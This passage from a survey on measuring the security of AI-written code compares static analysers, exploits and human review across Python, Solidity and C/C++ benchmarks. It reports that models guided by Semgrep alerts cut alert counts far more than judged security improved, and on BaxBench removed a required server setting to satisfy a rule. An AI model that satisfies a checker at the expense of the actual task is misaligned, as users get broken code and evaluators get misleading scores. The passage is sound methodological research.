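| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 14B | 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 72B | 280 | 81.1% | 80.0% | 5.3% | 94.7% |
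| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek | 347 | 62.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 14B | 53 | 56.6% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 72B | 181 | 58.0% | 61.2% | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek | 211 | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93.8% | 6.2% |

The precision figures should be read against the share of programs that were insecure. For one model on SecEvalPlus, precision was 80%, but 81.1% of the model's working programs were insecure, so picking programs at random would have done as well. Recall on SecEvalPlus was very low, with the analysers flagging only 26 of the 531 working but insecure programs that the three models wrote. Many of the weaknesses that SecEvalPlus targets have no visible pattern for a rule to match.

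The analysers flagged 32% of DeepSeek's exploitable BaxBench applications and, calculated from the same figures, 36% of the others. An application without a flag was therefore slightly more likely to be exploitable than one with a flag, which makes the flags unsuitable as labels. In the notation of the Rogan–Gladen correction, *a* is about equal to *b*, so no correction can recover the true rate. It is a coincidence that the analysers flagged 34% of the applications overall, not far from the 41% that exploits could break.

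Recall is high on RiskyPy because its makers chose tasks that trigger the analysers. The flags are still nearly useless, because the analysers also flagged 86% of the DeepSeek programs that the judge considered safe.

The RiskyPy results also show, with real data, the reversed ranking from the earlier example of two assistants. Across all programs, working or not, the analysers flagged 90% of DeepSeek's and about 75% of each Qwen model's, so DeepSeek looks the least safe of the three. By the judge's verdicts it was the safest, with 46% of its programs insecure, compared with 52% for the smaller Qwen model and 58% for the larger. The judge can be wrong, but DeepSeek's working programs were also safer than the Qwen models' when measured by exploits and security tests on the other two benchmarks.

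The study covers only Python and two fairly simple analysers with unmodified rules. A more thorough tool might do better, although in the comparison described earlier, CodeQL, which traces how data moves through a program, found far fewer weaknesses in Copilot's code than people did.

### Writing code to please the analyser

Lunghi and colleagues mainly studied whether an analyser's alerts can help a model write safer code. In one of their methods, Steering, Semgrep checks the program after every line. When it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue. A second method, Comment, puts the warning into the code as a comment instead. They also tested FDSP with Bandit and with Semgrep. This older method shows the model the analyser's report on the finished program and asks for repairs.

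Four methods, each tested with three models, give 12 comparisons on RiskyPy. In all 12, the share of programs that worked and raised no alerts from the analysers rose significantly, by between 12 and 48 percentage points. Only two of the 12 comparisons were significant successes by the judge's standard.

| Method and model | Change in working programs without alerts | Change in working programs judged secure |
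|---|---|---|
| Steering, DeepSeek | +47.0 points | +11.9 points |
| FDSP with Semgrep, DeepSeek | +48.4 points | +9.1 points (not significant) |
| FDSP with Semgrep, Qwen 14B | +28.8 points | −4.1 points (not significant) |

Asking DeepSeek to criticise and revise its own code, without an analyser, raised the share of working, secure programs by 11.0 percentage points, so much of Steering's gain may come from the second attempt rather than the alerts. A researcher who used Semgrep both to guide the model and to score its code would have reported a much larger improvement than the judge found.

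On BaxBench, the alerts made the models' code worse. The specification requires each server to accept connections from outside its container, but a Semgrep rule forbids the setting that allows this. The prompt told the models to put the task first if it conflicted with the alerts, but they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases.

Testing code with exploits can also mislead unless the benchmark requires the program to work, because a server that accepts no outside connections is useless but can't be attacked from outside. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that the exploits could break fell from 32% to 22%, but the share that were both working and secure also fell, from 39% to 29%.

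Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, used an analyser at a different stage, to filter training data. Bandit flagged 6% of the 113,811 functions in their set. They trained one model on the full set and another on the set without the flagged functions, then compared the code the two models wrote. They checked this code with Bandit and by hand. The manual review reduces the circularity of using Bandit both to filter the data and to check the results, but they used only five prompts and most of the code was too broken to judge. The filtered model did write a safer database query than the other, but a single query is very little evidence.

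### Benchmarks for Solidity

Benchmarks of AI-written smart contracts rely heavily on Slither. In *SmartEval*, GPT-4o-mini wrote 9,000 contracts from plain-language specifications, then audited them for eight categories of vulnerability. If it rated the problems as medium or worse, it revised the contract using the audit report. *SmartEval* also ran Slither before and after revision.

The auditor found an average of 2.8 problems per contract before revision and 0.7 after, a fall of 75%. Slither's count fell by 44%, from 6.4 to 3.6. The auditor's figure is circular because the reviser worked from the auditor's own list of problems. Slither's smaller figure is a more believable measure of improvement, though it counts alarms rather than confirmed flaws.

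The 79.4% agreement between the auditor and Slither is more impressive if Slither rarely reports the category in question. If Slither found an input-validation problem in 75% of all contracts, for example, an auditor that picked contracts at random would score 75%. If Slither found one in only 20%, 79.4% would be strong evidence that the two tools were reacting to the same thing. The figure was published without that baseline or a kappa.

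The comparison also includes only contracts the auditor flagged, so it leaves out those in which only Slither found a problem and those in which both missed one. It matches problems by category, so the two count as agreeing even if the auditor objects to one function and Slither to another. The 79.4% agreement is some evidence that the auditor's alarms aren't random, but it doesn't measure the auditor's accuracy and can't be used to correct a measured rate of insecure code.

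*SmartEval* also compared its automatic scores with scores given by three doctoral students, and the averages differed by 0.34 points out of 100. But these scores measure how faithfully and cleanly a contract follows its specification, with no separate mark for security. The comparison also uses the students' average for 30 contracts and the automatic average for all 9,000, so it doesn't show that the students' scores and the automatic scores agreed on any particular contract.

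In *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts*, Slither is the only oracle. Three models wrote 1,033 contracts from 34 prompts, and a contract counted as vulnerable if Slither reported at least one problem of low, medium or high severity. Even with a single oracle, the ranking of the models depends on what one counts:

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
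| Contracts with at least one finding | 47.4% | 53.2% | over 75% |
| High-severity findings | 24 | 41 | 16 |
| All findings | 232 | 294 | 564 |
| Average length in lines | 33 | 59 | 222 |
| Findings per 1,000 lines | 20 | 14 | 8 |

Sonnet looks worst by the first row, the study's main measure, and best by the second and the last. Its contracts are nearly seven times as long as GPT-4.1's, which gives Slither more code to flag. The study reports no manual check of the findings, so we can't tell how many of those in any row are real.

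One of the study's prompts also asks for vulnerable code. The researchers derived their prompts from contracts with known flaws, including one that pays refunds to a list of addresses. The resulting prompt asks for a contract that cancels the whole transaction if any refund fails. This is the original flaw, because a single recipient who refuses the payment can block everybody else's refund. An assistant that follows the prompt faithfully will write a vulnerable contract, and the benchmark will count the flaw against the assistant.

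SolAgent, which writes Solidity code in repeated rounds, has the same circularity as the guided Python programs. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SolAgent*, give the model a list of failing functional tests from the testing tool Forge and a list of security problems to remove from Slither. They also use Slither to score the result. In their example of a successful repair, the model moves an external call after the lines that update the contract's records, as in the repair to `withdraw`.

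SolAgent's best security result came with GPT-5-Mini, whose code had 39.77% fewer Slither findings than the human-written originals (156 against 259 in 73 files). The model used Slither's reports to decide what to fix, so a drop was expected. Without the reports, however, GPT-5-Mini's code had slightly fewer findings (117 against 125 in the 67 files that both versions could compile). Removing them raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's count by 16%.

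So Slither's advice cannot explain most of GPT-5-Mini's improvement. Missing features may explain some of it, because incomplete code gives Slither less to flag. With this model, SolAgent's code passed 57% of the functional tests, while the human code passed all of them. The developers give the same explanation for plain GPT-5-Mini, which had 57% fewer findings than the human code in the few files that compiled. The separate Forge tests are the more trustworthy part of the evaluation, and SolAgent did well on them. With Sonnet, it passed 64% of the tests, up from 26% for Sonnet alone.

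### Three tools and a hundred functions

Most benchmarks set the assistant an artificial task. *LLMVul* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) instead uses code that developers had accepted. Farhad and Dass searched public C and C++ projects for changes whose records credit an AI tool, such as Claude Code or Copilot, and extracted 21,430 distinct functions. They checked each function with Semgrep, a scanner called Flawfinder, and a list of 54 text patterns. They labelled a function vulnerable if at least two of these checks flagged it, uncertain if one did, and safe if none did.

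This voting rule labelled 1,540 functions (7.2%) as vulnerable, 17,211 as safe and 2,679 as uncertain. The totals for each tool imply that all three flagged 740 functions as vulnerable. Requiring a unanimous vote would therefore have lowered the vulnerable share to 3.5%, while requiring only one vote would have raised it to 19.7%. As a rate of insecure AI-written code, the 7.2% figure mostly reflects the choice of voting rule.

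Two of the voting methods, Flawfinder and the text patterns, also check code against similar lists of dangerous functions. A call to `strcpy` could easily get both votes even if an earlier line had made sure that the text would fit. The tools labelled 411 of the 1,540 functions with little more than a general warning that they use something dangerous.

Farhad and Dass checked the labels by reading 100 of the functions marked vulnerable. They report a high kappa of 0.79, but this measures how well they agreed with each other, not how often the tools were right. If each had rejected half of the labels and they had disagreed about ten or eleven functions, kappa would still have been about 0.79. They don't report the share of labels they confirmed, which users of the dataset need to know. The sample also contained no functions labelled safe, so it can't be used to estimate how many flaws the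 tools missed. Farhad and Dass cite a study in which six analysers together found only 7.6% of the vulnerabilities that formal proofs had established in AI-written code.

SecureVibeBench, another benchmark for C and C++, checks code both by running it and by analysing it statically. How this affects the results depends on how the benchmark combines the two verdicts. If one alarm is enough to fail a program, the static analyser's false alarms count against the assistant, but if both are required, a vulnerable program passes whenever either check misses the flaw.

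### Copilot, the flaw and the fix

*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) is the study closest to similarity labelling. The researchers chose 153 places in C and C++ projects where a developer had written a vulnerability that somebody later fixed. They cut each file off just before the flaw, asked Copilot to continue, and compared its top suggestion with both the original flaw and the fix.

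A Copilot suggestion that exactly matched one of the two versions of the code received that version's label. For the 87 suggestions that matched neither, three programmers compared Copilot's code with both versions, without being told which was vulnerable, and chose the one it resembled more in function and logic, or neither. A suggestion moved to a new category if at least two of the three agreed.

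| Copilot's suggestion | Exact matches | Added by the programmers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original flaw | 35 | 16 | 51 (33%) |
| The fix | 31 | 8 | 39 (25%) |
| Neither | | | 63 (41%) |

This is similarity labelling done by programmers instead of an embedding. It has two advantages over SmartEmbed's method. First, the programmers compared each suggestion with both the faulty and the repaired version, as VulCoCo does. Second, Copilot's code sits in the same place in the same file as the original, so a match is much less likely to be a harmless copy in a different setting.

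The 16 suggestions that people added to the first row are less certain than the 35 exact matches. In one example, the flawed code checks an image's size with one function and resets two values if the check fails, while the fix calls a different function. Copilot called the first function but left out the reset, and the programmers grouped its suggestion with the flawed code. They may be right, but they judged by resemblance, and nobody tried to exploit Copilot's code.

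Asare and colleagues left the remaining 63 suggestions unclassified and acknowledge that they know little about how secure these are. This is more honest than using a similarity threshold to label everything below it as safe. But it means that Copilot could have repeated the original flaw in anywhere from 33% of cases, if none of the 63 contained it, to 75%, if all of them did. Any of the 153 suggestions could also contain other vulnerabilities, which the study did not look for.

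These numbers don't show that Copilot is less likely than human developers to write insecure code. A human wrote the flaw in all 153 cases, so the human failure rate is 100% by construction. A fair comparison would also need to include cases where the developer wrote secure code and Copilot might not have.

The cases also come from Big-Vul, where the audits found that roughly half or more of the vulnerability labels were wrong. The error rate here is probably lower, because Asare and colleagues used only fixes that changed a single block of code in one file. That excludes many of the unrelated changes that caused errors in Big-Vul, but not the cases where its makers picked the wrong commit.

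### Whether any benchmark uses similarity labels

None of these benchmarks labels code by embedding similarity or uses a classifier trained on such labels. The judge for RiskyPy and the auditor in *SmartEval* are general-purpose language models. The closest thing to a trained judge is the classifier that Wu and colleagues used to reward a code-writing model, and its labels came largely from commits that fixed vulnerabilities. One of the many other benchmarks may use similarity-based labels.

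Similarity labels would most likely enter a benchmark indirectly. A researcher might use a ready-made detector to decide which code is insecure without checking where the detector's training labels came from.

Pattern-matching analysers already make milder versions of the errors that a similarity-based detector would make. A rule that flags a dangerous function by name treats careful and careless uses alike, much as a word count does with the two versions of `withdraw`. Such errors can be common when the task itself calls for a risky-looking function. On RiskyPy, the analysers flagged 86% of the safe DeepSeek programs.

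### What exploits avoid and what they miss

An exploit avoids this kind of error because it tests what the code does. A test for reentrancy could have an attacking contract call `withdraw` again during the first payment, then check whether it took out more than it deposited. The faulty version fails this test and the repaired one passes, however similar they look. None of the three Solidity evaluations above uses exploits, but *SmartEval* names tests that run the contract as the most useful next step.

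The same test would miss a contract in which `withdraw` is safe but the attacker can use the pause to call another function, such as one that transfers the balance to an accomplice. Exploits detect only the flaws that their writers thought to test for. Vero and colleagues started from a list of suspected attacks and extended it by studying solutions written by people and by GPT-4o, partly with the help of a commercial analyser. The resulting exploits cover 13 kinds of weakness. A newer model may write flaws that none of those solutions contained, just as a vulnerable contract may resemble none of the seeds. An exploit also follows only one of the paths through a program that static analysis can, in principle, consider.

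However, the errors of exploits run almost entirely in one direction. If exploits raise no false alarms, *b* is zero and the formula for the observed rate becomes

observed rate = true rate × *a*

where *a* is the share of insecure programs that the exploits can break. Every assistant then looks safer than it is. But if *a* is the same for two assistants, the ratio between their rates is correct: one that writes insecure code twice as often will also appear to do so twice as often. A static analyser with many false alarms would bring the two rates closer together. Exploits can still put the wrong assistant first if they cover one assistant's typical flaws much better than the other's.

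To measure *a*, reviewers have to read some programs by hand, but only ones that survived the exploits. Suppose an assistant writes 400 working programs and the exploits break 160. Reviewers read 100 of the other 240, chosen at random, and find a real vulnerability in 20. That suggests about 48 of the 240 are insecure, so the exploits caught 160 of roughly 208 insecure programs, or 77%, and about 52% of the assistant's programs are insecure instead of 40%. The benchmark can also turn the reviewers' findings into new exploits and run them against every other assistant's code.
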